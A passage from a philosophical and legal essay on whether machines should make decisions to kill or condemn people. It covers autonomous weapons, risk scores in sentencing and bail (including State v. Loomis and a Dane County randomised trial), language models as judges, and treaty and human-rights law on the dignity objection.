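A rule would treat everyone it covers alike. Armies already restrict fire more tightly than the law requires, and they could program a weapon not to shoot at bathers, unarmed men in the open or, as Zając suggests, fighters below a certain height, who are probably children. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines able to hold back in this way would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. They also warn that a machine that imitated human restraint might imitate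 human fear and hatred too.

A machine that spares someone because its orders require it is not showing mercy, though the people who wrote the orders might be. A government that declares an amnesty pardons people whom no official has considered individually, and they still have reason to be grateful. But for Heyns, a generous rule only raises the first threshold, because it changes which attacks the weapon may make and still leaves nobody to look at the person targeted and reconsider. Such a rule would also miss cases its drafters did not foresee, and an officer drafting rules of engagement is unlikely to think of a man holding up his trousers. A system that learned from many examples of human restraint might spare him without anyone having decided to.

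The man himself might not mind. He would have good reason to prefer machines that always spared people in his position to riflemen who occasionally did.

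## Being judged and sentenced by an algorithm

Unlike the man in Orwell's story, who may never have known that anyone was deciding whether he would live, a convicted defendant stands in front of the person deciding about him. Decades before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons, critics of computers argued that a machine should not replace that person.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the patient's statements into questions. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists hoped that such programs would treat hundreds of patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people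 ought not to give computers certain tasks, including judging, even if computers can do them. He granted that computers might sometimes decide correctly, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *The Limits of Computation*, 2023).

This is already the claim that a correct decision can still be the wrong kind of decision. The computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed the reasoning into three steps: it is wrong to have people treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into words; so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require such understanding. Buchanan thought the first step was harder to apply than it looks, because we sometimes want to be treated anonymously, as when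 we vote. A defendant might likewise welcome a judge who could not see his skin colour.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. His answer, according to Weizenbaum's book, was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself obscene. Both men thought computers should not do what nobody should do, but they disagreed about whether a task that is fine for a human can be wrong for a machine that does it well.

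In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that he had set any limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that it would learn from experiences so unlike ours that its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. He also worried about how machine treatment affects the person who receives it. He thought a surgeon has to treat a patient partly as an object in order to cut, but should remember that the patient is a whole person, and that the patient must never be led to regard himself as a mere object. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who are deaf, mute and blind miss much of ordinary experience and still develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This is a fair reply to the claim that different experience rules out understanding, but people who cannot see or hear still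 have bodies, families and a fear of death, which is most of what Weizenbaum thought a computer lacked.

Weizenbaum's wording leaves it unclear whether he thought the prohibition was permanent. "Always and necessarily" sounds permanent. But he ends the same passage, which *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes at greater length, by saying that because we cannot now make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". That reason would no longer apply if someone found out how to make them wise.

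D'Amato, by contrast, asked what we would lose if computers decided cases. He imagined that the law had become completely determinate, so that a jury could find the facts, a clerk could type them in, and a computer could return a number. A positive number would mean that the plaintiff had won, and a number close to 1 that the law was almost entirely on the plaintiff's side. He asked whether "human judgment" is "just a euphemism for arbitrariness, discretion, or bias". A judge may favour deferential litigants without realising it, while a computer would ignore deference unless somebody programmed it in. That argument was reasonable in 1977, but software that learns from past cases can pick up a bias that nobody put there. His assumption that the law is determinate also fits sentencing badly, because statutes usually give the judge a range and let her choose within it.

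### How a risk score reaches a sentence

Courts today mostly use risk-assessment tools, which are more modest than D'Amato's computer. These tools score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Developers search the records of past offenders for facts that went with rearrest within a certain period, such as a young age at first arrest, and give each fact a weight. For a new defendant, the software combines the weighted facts into a total and ranks it against the totals of a reference group. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a critical account of the best-known American case, notes that officials use such scores for sentencing, parole and places on rehabilitation programmes.

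Suppose that 60 of every 100 past offenders with a certain risk score were arrested again. The tool will class a new defendant with that score as high risk, but no one can tell from the calculation whether he will be arrested again.

In the American case, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee the police. The judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Loomis a high risk. Its 137 questions cover criminal history, work, education, social life, drug use and beliefs, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016). The judge cited the report and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

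Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated his right to due process. The company that made it kept the formula secret, so he could not challenge its validity. He said he was denied an individual sentence because the score described people like him rather than him in particular. He also objected that it took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected these arguments but restricted how judges may use the tool. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the formula is a trade secret, that the scores are based on group data, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Justice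 Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that the court allowed the tool by "circumscribing its use", as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported. In a concurring opinion, Justice Abrahamson added that a sentencing court that considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She also complained that the justices had not understood how COMPAS worked.

When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, Wisconsin's lawyers Schimel and Tseytlin (2017) wrote in *Brief in Opposition* that the judge had considered the score but not based the sentence on it. The Court declined to hear the case. The tool's vendor, equivant, likewise stresses on its page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the score did not determine the outcome.

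If that description is accurate, no algorithm sentenced Loomis. The restrictions suggest that the justices would have objected if one had, because the court required judges to have independent reasons for a sentence besides the score. But the court also barred judges from using scores to decide who goes to prison while letting them use low scores to divert offenders from it, and these two uses are hard to distinguish. Nor did it explain what a human judge supplies that a better tool could not.

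### One person or one of a group

Loomis's second complaint gives one possible explanation, that a defendant is owed a judgement about himself. Two men might have the same score even though one of them has spent the months since his arrest nursing his dying mother and has stopped drinking. If the questionnaire does not cover these facts, the score will not reflect them, but a judge who hears them can take them into account.

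Human judges generalise too. A judge who thinks that young men with drug habits usually reoffend is also comparing the defendant with a group, but from memory and with no record of who was in it. Anyone who predicts what a stranger will do has to reason from what other people have done. So the objection has to be that the tool considers too few facts about the defendant, and this applies less to a program that reads his whole file than to a questionnaire.

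Human judges also have a poor record on this point. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge gave fifty federal judges identical files and asked each to choose a sentence. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years with no fine to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. A sentence that depends on which judge is sitting does not reflect who the offender is and what he did. Congress later imposed sentencing guidelines, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), the economist and lawyer Crystal Yang found that differences between judges roughly doubled afterwards. Rules can evidently reduce these differences without any machine, but the stricter they are, the more they resemble the mandatory penalties that Heyns condemned in his analogy.

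In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) doubts that defendants or anyone else should have such a right. Many governments have endorsed one, but Huq complains that no jurisdiction has said precisely what it involves. *The right to human decision* lists judicial rulings among the decisions at stake. Huq examines the possible justifications, including people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves and in receiving reasons. According to the Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he concludes that each falls short and that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. If a machine decides badly, he would rather require its designers to fix it.

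Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that the flaws of human judges do not show that a machine would do better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. This is a good warning against mistaking consistency for accuracy, since a program can make the same mistake about ten thousand defendants. But Huq's proposal does not assume that machines are already better. If Solove and Matsumi are right about today's algorithms, a right to the better decision would for now give most defendants a human judge. Someone who wants a human judge even when the machine is better needs a reason other than the quality of individual attention.

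### Being heard and answered

Courts let defendants speak before sentencing, and they expect judges to respond. A hearing can bring out facts the judge did not know, but people also value it as a form of respect. A judge who passes sentence without listening treats the defendant as a problem to be dealt with, even if nothing the defendant could have said would have changed the sentence.

Weizenbaum wrote in 1972, in a remark that Berry quotes, that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, there is "finally no basis on which one can challenge" it. Loomis's complaint about the secret formula is a practical version of this objection. But secrecy is a commercial decision, and a state could refuse to buy any tool whose workings it is not allowed to publish. Defence lawyers could then test the formula far more thoroughly than they can test a judge's thinking.

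Language models can reply in writing to every point a defendant raises, which makes the demand for an answer easier to meet, at least on the surface. Officials in Nevada planned something similar for appeals over unemployment benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in which a program would read the hearing transcript and documents, then write its own analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. Officials hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would get signed reasons, but the referee could hardly weigh what the claimant had said in five minutes.

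One objection is that text of this kind is not an answer, because the reasons in it may not be what produced the result. But the same is true of many human judgments, and D'Amato observes that judges are very good at rationalising their results in legal language. A better objection is that a judge who gives a reason commits herself to it, so the next defendant can hold her to it and a higher court can reverse her if it is bad. But this depends on how courts treat reasons, and a court system could publish a machine's reasons, bind itself to follow them in later cases and let defendants appeal against them.

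A machine could in principle hear a defendant, if being heard means that what he says can change the outcome and that he gets reasons he can contest. If being heard requires that somebody has understood him, the question is again the one Weizenbaum and McCarthy disputed.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Some lawyers have looked for an objection to machine judges that would hold however much machines improved. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy those who judge should be people who could themselves be judged. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of assault lives under the same law and may one day be tried by a jury herself. She therefore decides with a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict is also a case of citizens ruling themselves. A machine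 cannot go to prison, so it judges others without facing judgment itself. They say the legal system will be ready for machine judges when machines can also be defendants.

Judges are often unlikely to end up in the defendant's position. A prosperous judge of sixty will probably never face a charge of street robbery, and she will certainly not be tried in a juvenile court. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that her position under the law matters, not the odds. But then the machine itself may not need to occupy that position. If a legislature adopted sentencing software for everyone, its members and the voters who elected them would be subject to it too. Citizens would still be ruling themselves through the general rule, though not through each verdict.

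Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a related objection. He accepts that role reversal is necessary while humans are judging, but thinks it serves further ends that AI judges might achieve in other ways. Suppose one of those ends is restraint. Human judges may need to imagine themselves as the defendant to avoid being cruel, whereas designers could limit a machine's severity directly. If role reversal were valuable only for such effects, a machine that produced them would not need it.

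The later article *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) ties the idea to mercy, which it describes as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Mercy has a firmer place in courts than on battlefields, because the law itself provides for pardons and suspended sentences. But mercy can be as unfair in court as in war, since a judge may find it hard to imagine being someone whose life is nothing like hers. Role reversal does not remove that unfairness and may contribute to it.

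The theory at least makes clear where humans are needed. Henderson, in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, thinks machines could replace defence lawyers entirely, and perhaps prosecutors too, as long as a judge or jury who could trade places with the accused makes the final decision.

### Punishment as a message

A parking fine and a parking charge may cost the same, but only the fine expresses disapproval. The philosopher Antony Duff built a theory of criminal justice on this difference, most fully in *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001). On his account, a court holds a trial to call a citizen to answer a charge of wrongdoing. If it convicts him, it tells him on behalf of the community that he did wrong. In sentencing him, it presses him to face what he did and gives him a way to apologise by undergoing the punishment. He remains free to reject all this, but the court must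 address him as someone who could accept it.

If punishment is meant to communicate blame, someone has to do the blaming. A program can print "you did wrong", but it does not blame anyone, just as a greetings card does not wish anyone well. A defendant sentenced by a machine would therefore suffer the penalty without the condemnation that is supposed to justify it. This is a reason to have a human judge even if the machine makes no mistakes.

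Kant says that a court must find a criminal punishable before anyone considers what use his punishment might be to himself or to others (6:331). This counts against adding years to a sentence because of a risk score. It counts equally against a human judge adding years on a hunch that the man is dangerous, because Kant is objecting to punishing people for the sake of future benefits, whoever calculates them.

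Duff's theory has its own difficulty, because the judge delivers the state's condemnation rather than her own. Her sentence still condemns if she privately thinks the law absurd or if a statute has fixed the penalty. Drivers caught by a speed camera get a letter that no official may have read, and most understand it as a reprimand. Perhaps a state could condemn a robber through a machine as it now does through a judge.

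Defenders of the objection can reply that it is not enough for a person to announce the sentence. To condemn a man is to express a judgement that he is to blame, and if a machine weighed the evidence and set the penalty, the state would be announcing a judgement that nobody had made. This seems right for serious crimes, and it explains why the speeding letter troubles us less, since the legislature has already settled what exceeding the limit deserves. Even on this view, a judge could use a machine's proposal if she studied it, found it just and adopted it as her own.

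The argument is too narrow to support the whole dignity objection. It applies only to decisions that assign blame, so it does not cover decisions about benefits or bail, where the defendant has not been convicted of anything. It also does not cover the soldier on the hillside, because his enemies are not condemning him. Even in the courtroom, it will not persuade people who think the point of punishment is to deter crime.

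### How fair people find robot judges

Defendants might have a complaint whatever the public thinks, but courts also depend on people accepting their decisions as fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which Americans read descriptions of legal proceedings, including criminal ones, and rated how fair the procedure was. Some participants read about a human judge and others about an artificial one. The descriptions also varied in whether the person affected had a hearing and whether people could interpret the decision.

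Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the artificial judge's ratings, and in some conditions participants rated a machine with them as fair as a human without them. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that it could not understand the litigant's point of view.

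This weakens the case for basing a right to a human judge on what people already feel. If accuracy and thoroughness drive the preference, it may fade as the machines improve, much as American opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people hear that the weapons make fewer errors. However, the participants were imagining somebody else's case from a short description, and a person facing a six-year sentence may care about things that they did not.

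### Language models on the bench

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Across four versions of the file, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy had none. The judges had shown the reverse pattern. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

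*Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a second experiment, in which 61 federal judges had decided a car accident dispute that depended on which state's law applied. The newer GPT-5 always reached the result that the researchers counted as legally correct, while the judges did so in only about half of their decisions.

The models appear to come close to D'Amato's ideal of law without the judge's personal inclinations, but neither test was about sentencing. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether a court convicted him lawfully, while his remorse or terrible childhood often does affect how long he should spend in prison. A model that is never moved by sympathy might therefore be an excellent appeal judge but a harsh sentencer. It might also sentence well if its instructions made remorse legally relevant, which these experiments did not examine.

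A model can be unaffected by sympathy and still be prejudiced. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, had several older language models decide imaginary murder cases in which the only information about the defendant was a sample of his writing. The models chose death over life imprisonment in about 28% of cases when the sample was in African American English and about 23% when it was in standard American English, although the prompts didn't mention race. This result contradicts D'Amato's expectation that a computer would be impartial about any trait its programmers left out.

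### The courtroom and the battlefield

A defendant's position differs from a soldier's in ways that matter to almost every version of the dignity objection. He is present and can speak, and he usually has a lawyer to speak for him. He has already surrendered to the people who hold him, so nobody has to decide about him in seconds or at the risk of their own lives. Unless the sentence is death, a higher court can correct it while he is still alive.

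The demand for a human is stronger in court than in war in one respect. A defendant would lose a hearing, reasons and a judge who looks at him if a court replaced them with a printed score, whereas a soldier has no hearing to lose. Insisting on a human also has less serious drawbacks in court, mostly expense and delay, although delay is serious for a prisoner who waits months in a cell for a free courtroom.

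But the chance to appeal also makes machine judgement easier to defend. A court could let software propose a sentence and give every defendant the right to have a human judge decide it afresh. A defendant who accepted the machine's sentence would have chosen it, which no target of an autonomous weapon can do. That choice would mean little if refusing the machine brought a much longer wait or a harsher sentence, as often happens to defendants who turn down plea bargains. Without such pressure, it would be hard to argue that the robber who accepted the machine's six-year sentence had been wronged by not seeing a judge.

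## Whether the machine or a person makes the decision

The right to have a human judge decide a case afresh helps a defendant only if the judge really decides and does not just sign what the software proposed. The dignity objection as a whole also depends on who decides, because it assumes that machines make decisions to kill or condemn. Some people deny this. They think designers and commanders make all the choices and an autonomous weapon only carries them out, so being killed by one violates a person's dignity no more than being killed by an artillery crew.

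### Does the weapon decide anything?

Opponents of autonomous weapons have partly conceded that the machine does not make the decision. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) recounts Heyns's view that robots have no free will and only do what people have programmed them to do. If that is right, it seems odd to object that a robot decided to kill somebody.

But even if the weapon decides nothing, a person may not have decided to kill this particular man. When a lottery machine draws a ticket, the organisers have decided that somebody will win, but nobody has decided who. Similarly, a commander can decide that a weapon will kill enemy fighters in a valley without deciding that it will kill any particular one. As the Turkish news channel Anews explains, the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Defenders of the objection can therefore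 drop the claim that the machine decides and argue that nobody decided this particular man would die.

Their critics will say that a lottery is the wrong comparison, because the weapon follows criteria that the commander has adopted. If an examination board sets a pass mark and has a computer grade the papers, we say that the board failed a candidate who scored below the mark, even if it never thought about her individually. On this view, the commander likewise decides about every fighter in the valley by adopting a rule that covers them all.

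Which comparison is better depends on how much the rule leaves open. A pass mark and the candidate's answers settle the result, but an instruction to attack enemy fighters still requires a judgement about whether, say, a man carrying a rifle near a farmhouse is one. If software makes that judgement in ways its users could not have foreseen, the commander has settled less than the examination board has. Perišić reports a related point from Heyns, that a machine rigidly following its program may behave unpredictably in the changing conditions of a battle, and that this undermines the autonomy of the people who made it.

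### One soldier and three ways to kill him

Suppose a captain responsible for the valley where the soldier on the hillside is posted could cause his death in three ways.

She might pick him out herself. She watches the hillside through a drone's camera, sees a man with a rifle, becomes convinced that he is an enemy soldier and orders a missile strike. In this case she has clearly decided that he will die, and she could have spared him by doing nothing.

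She might instead approve a list of forty people whom software has classed as enemy fighters by combining phone records, drone footage and other data. The soldier is on the list. If she examines the evidence against him and considers whether to attack him, she decides about him much as before, although the software has chosen whom she considers. If she approves all forty names in two minutes, she spends an average of three seconds on each, and never considers whether to remove him, although she could.

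Or she might only launch a weapon instructed to patrol the valley for six hours and attack enemy fighters. It finds the soldier in the fifth hour, while she is asleep. She could have saved him by cancelling the mission or narrowing the instructions, but she did not know he existed, so she had no reason to do either for his sake.

Military writers usually describe such arrangements by the human's place in a loop. As Perišić defines the terms, a human "in the loop" takes part in the decision to use force, a human "on the loop" supervises the system, and a system with the human "out of the loop" runs without supervision. These terms do not capture an important difference, because the captain is in the loop whether she studies the soldier's entry or approves forty names without reading them.

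They can also exaggerate a difference. If the captain launches the weapon at a hillside where she can see only one man, and it strikes him ten seconds later, she has decided about him even though the weapon technically selected the target. How many people her order could apply to, how long it stays in force and what she knows about those people matter more than whether the weapon selected the target. An army can limit the area and the duration, which brings her order closer to a decision about particular people. But unless only one person is within reach under those limits, she still has not decided about anyone individually.

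An officer who shells a trench does not decide about each man in it either. Defenders of the dignity objection could reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, singles out a soldier and classifies him as someone to kill, and they may think that only a person should do that. This difference is real, but it is not clear that it makes the weapon worse, because the same sorting spares the farmer standing next to the soldier.

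### Target lists in recent wars

Armies already use software to help choose targets. The Israeli military has said publicly that it used an AI-based system called the Gospel to produce targets faster in the war in Gaza.

Much more serious allegations concern another Israeli system, Lavender. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said they often spent about twenty seconds on a target, mainly to check that he was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

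Neither account describes the software as launching attacks by itself. They differ on how much thought people gave to each name, which is what matters for the dignity objection. Published evidence may not resolve this. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

If the officers' account is true, the error rate is grounds for a grave complaint on behalf of the people the system wrongly marked. The dignity objection would also cover the militants it marked correctly. Checking that a target is male hardly counts as deciding about him, because about half the population would pass the same check. An operator who does no more than this is close to what Asaro called an automaton.

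There is less evidence about weapons that need no approval. Perišić cites a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts as the first UN account of autonomous weapons in use. The panel described drones used in Libya in 2020 that could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not make clear whether any had killed someone while operating that way.

### A randomised study of a risk score

Courts offer better evidence of how people respond to a machine's advice, because researchers can give the advice in some cases and withhold it in others. A team from Harvard did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest there, a court official decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return. The team's statistical papers call this official a judge.

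The study tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk-assessment tool that uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from one to six, and adds a warning if the risk of violence is high. Another formula turns these results into a recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain that court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record.

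Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the full trial. Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation agreed with it about 70% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. When they disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. In their 2024 preprint's counts, judges who saw the recommendation gave signature bonds to 162 people for whom the tool had recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 70 for whom it had not.

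Researchers cannot easily tell whether the advice improved decisions. When a judge demands cash from someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done on a signature bond, so researchers cannot simply count the judge's mistakes. But because the cases were split essentially at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. That share cancels out when researchers compare the groups, so they can estimate the difference between the error rates without knowing either rate.

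They found no significant improvement. Using the tool alone would have meant requiring cash from more people who would not have committed a new crime, and so would using Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers also tested. The full trial had similar results. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that among people who scored five for the risk of a new crime, 58% received signature bonds without the tool and 45% with it. But across all cases, 28% of people in the group with the tool and 27% in the group without it went on to new criminal activity, which was not a statistically significant difference. The team's best guesses are that the tool classified risk poorly and that bail deterred hardly anyone. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, also concludes that they have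 so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The comparison group is the most useful part of the study for the dignity objection. Judges followed the tool in three-quarters of cases, but they would have agreed with it nearly as often without seeing it, so the high rate of agreement doesn't show that they were rubber-stamping it. Similarly, a high rate of approval for a list of targets would not show that officers had stopped deciding. We would need to know whom they would have chosen without the list.

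A judge can also follow the machine's recommendation and still make the decision. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a second chance. The official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The score may have been decisive, as a colleague's opinion might have been, but only after the official had heard both sides.

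But these hearings were very different from a military operations room. The study gives no reason to expect the same independence from an officer who has forty names to review, no defence lawyer and an attack to launch that night.

### What human approval restores

Many governments and campaigners propose meaningful human control as the solution but disagree about how a treaty should word it. Perišić argues that a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. The operator also needs time to deliberate, proper training, good information and a clear mind, and must bear responsibility for the decision. She warns that people tend to trust a machine over their own judgment and to see what they expect, and that a system may process data too quickly for anyone to follow. Even so, she thinks a human should always be able to approve or reject a target, because moral agency cannot survive otherwise.

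Most of these requirements would also make attacks safer, because an operator with time and training will catch some of the machine's mistakes. But the soldier on the hillside is a lawful target, so there is no mistake to catch. If the operator's approval restores his dignity, it must do so in some way other than preventing a mistake.

One way to tell whether it does is to ask whether the captain would have responded differently if the facts about him had been different. If she would have noticed had he been wounded or about fourteen, her approval depended on who he was and what he was doing. If she would have approved the entry whatever it contained, he is in the same position as if the software had fired by itself. Such an approval only looks like a human decision. It may make matters worse, because it makes her look responsible for a judgement she was never in a position to make.

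Control over a weapon is also different from a decision about a person. The captain might understand exactly how her weapon behaves, confine it to one valley and be able to recall it at any moment, yet never consider the soldier as an individual. That kind of control would satisfy people who want somebody to understand what is at stake and take responsibility for it, but not Asaro, who wants a human decision in each use of force, or Heyns, who wants the target to have some hope of mercy. So human control can remedy indignity on some versions of the respect condition, but others require the control to be much more individual.

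### The dignity of those who delegate

Heyns worried about the people who use autonomous weapons as well as their targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the lawyer Saxon (2016) goes further and argues that an otherwise lawful killing by an autonomous weapon violates only the dignity of the living, including those who hand over the decision.

He rejects the victim's complaint because human soldiers have never owed their enemies a reason for killing them, and because civilians who die in a lawful attack are unlikely to know the reasoning behind it. In his view, dignity depends on "how we are treated and why, not who or what is treating us". He adds that international courts have often treated killing and degrading treatment as separate wrongs. But a court can distinguish the two offences without denying that a killing may be disrespectful. And if the reason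 for our treatment matters, defenders of the objection can reply that nobody in the soldier's case had a reason that concerned him in particular.

Saxon bases his argument on the idea that reasoning about grave matters is part of what gives human life its dignity. Quoting Heyns, he says that officials who leave the use of lethal force to a computer "cease to be moral agents". He expects faster weapons to make this worse, because people develop judgement by making difficult decisions and reflecting on them. If machines act too quickly for anyone to intervene, people will lose both the opportunity and the ability to use their judgement, and fewer will understand how to apply the law of war. He thinks talk of meaningful human control will become irrelevant at such speeds.

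He does not object to all delegation. An autopilot follows mechanical rules about things like altitude, whereas a weapon would have to apply complex and sometimes conflicting values. He admits that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers from danger and trauma, but he thinks this does not justify using them outside extraordinary circumstances.

The claim that people cease to be moral agents is an exaggeration. The captain who launches the weapon has made a serious moral choice, and we can blame her if it was reckless, which we could not do if she had stopped being a moral agent. More plausibly, she uses her moral judgement less often and may gradually get worse at it. We cannot learn from the Dane County trial whether this happens, because the same officials handled cases with and without the score, so a general loss of skill would have affected both groups of cases.

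"Dignity" also has a different sense in this argument. The captain cannot lose her inherent worth by delegating, any more than the soldier can lose his by being shot. She does give up some of her autonomy. A Kantian could say she fails to respect humanity in her own person, but would need a further argument, because people hand important decisions to doctors and lawyers without demeaning themselves.

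The argument is even harder to apply to citizens, in whose name the army acts. They did not choose individual targets when soldiers did the fighting either. Perišić, drawing on Rosert and Sauer, fears that a society with no casualties of its own and no moral burden from killing will lose touch with its basic values. That may be true, but piloted drones also spare a society casualties.

Even if delegation harms the people who delegate, this is a different wrong from the one the soldier may suffer. Suppose the weapon patrols for six hours, finds nobody and returns. The captain has given up the same decision, but there is no victim. Or suppose she agonises for days over whether to launch it, and it then kills a man. She has fully exercised her moral agency, but nobody has decided whether that particular man should be killed.

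Both wrongs may arise because nobody thought about the soldier. A doctor who signs off a scan without looking at it fails her patient and also falls short as a doctor, but only the patient can demand an apology. An argument about what the captain does to herself therefore cannot explain why the soldier has a complaint. The captain can also reply that her own dignity is hers to risk, particularly if the weapon would save other people's lives.

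## How treaties, courts and statutes use the dignity argument

Campaigners have tried for more than a decade to turn the dignity objection into law. A legal rule would bind the captain whatever she thought of her own dignity. We can test whether a rule depends on dignity by applying it to the soldier on the hillside and the robber who gets the right sentence. A rule meant only to prevent mistakes would not protect either of them. If a rule would forbid the machine's decision even in their cases, its defenders need a reason other than accuracy.

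### The Martens clause

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so lawyers who think these weapons are already unlawful must rely on a more general rule, often the Martens clause. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and states have repeated it in later treaties with small changes. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

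The clause mentions combatants, so it could in principle protect the soldier on the hillside. Human Rights Watch argues that the principles of humanity require respect for human dignity as well as life. If so, the clause already makes respect for dignity part of the law of war.

Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the Martens clause has by itself. On a modest reading, it confirms that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies, so an opponent of autonomous weapons would have to show that a custom against them exists. On a more ambitious reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence.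 Judges therefore seem unlikely to ban the use of accurate autonomous weapons against soldiers on the basis of the clause alone.

Another problem with appealing to public conscience is that surveys of what Americans actually think give mixed results. If the appeal is instead to what people ought to think, lawyers still need a philosophical argument that machines should not kill.

### The right to life

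The UN Human Rights Committee addressed autonomous weapons in General Comment 36 (2019), its interpretation of the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It wrote that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. In its view, states should not develop and deploy them, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life.

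A committee that cared only about accuracy would have no obvious reason to mention compassion. But the recommendation is conditional, and a state that could prove its weapon killed only lawful targets would have a good case that it met the condition, at least in war. General comments also do not bind states as treaties do, although they are authoritative interpretations.

The Committee was stricter about demonstrations in General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, where it wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention. Police officers may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and should first try to persuade people or calm them down. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could do this, or could reliably tell a violent protester from someone defending himself. These doubts are mostly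 about how well a machine would perform, but Heyns and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, came closer to an objection of principle in 2016, when they wrote that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

### A ban on targeting people

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. They would restrict the rest, for example by limiting them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. In a working paper for the last session of the UN's expert group, the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on targeting people (ICRC 2026).

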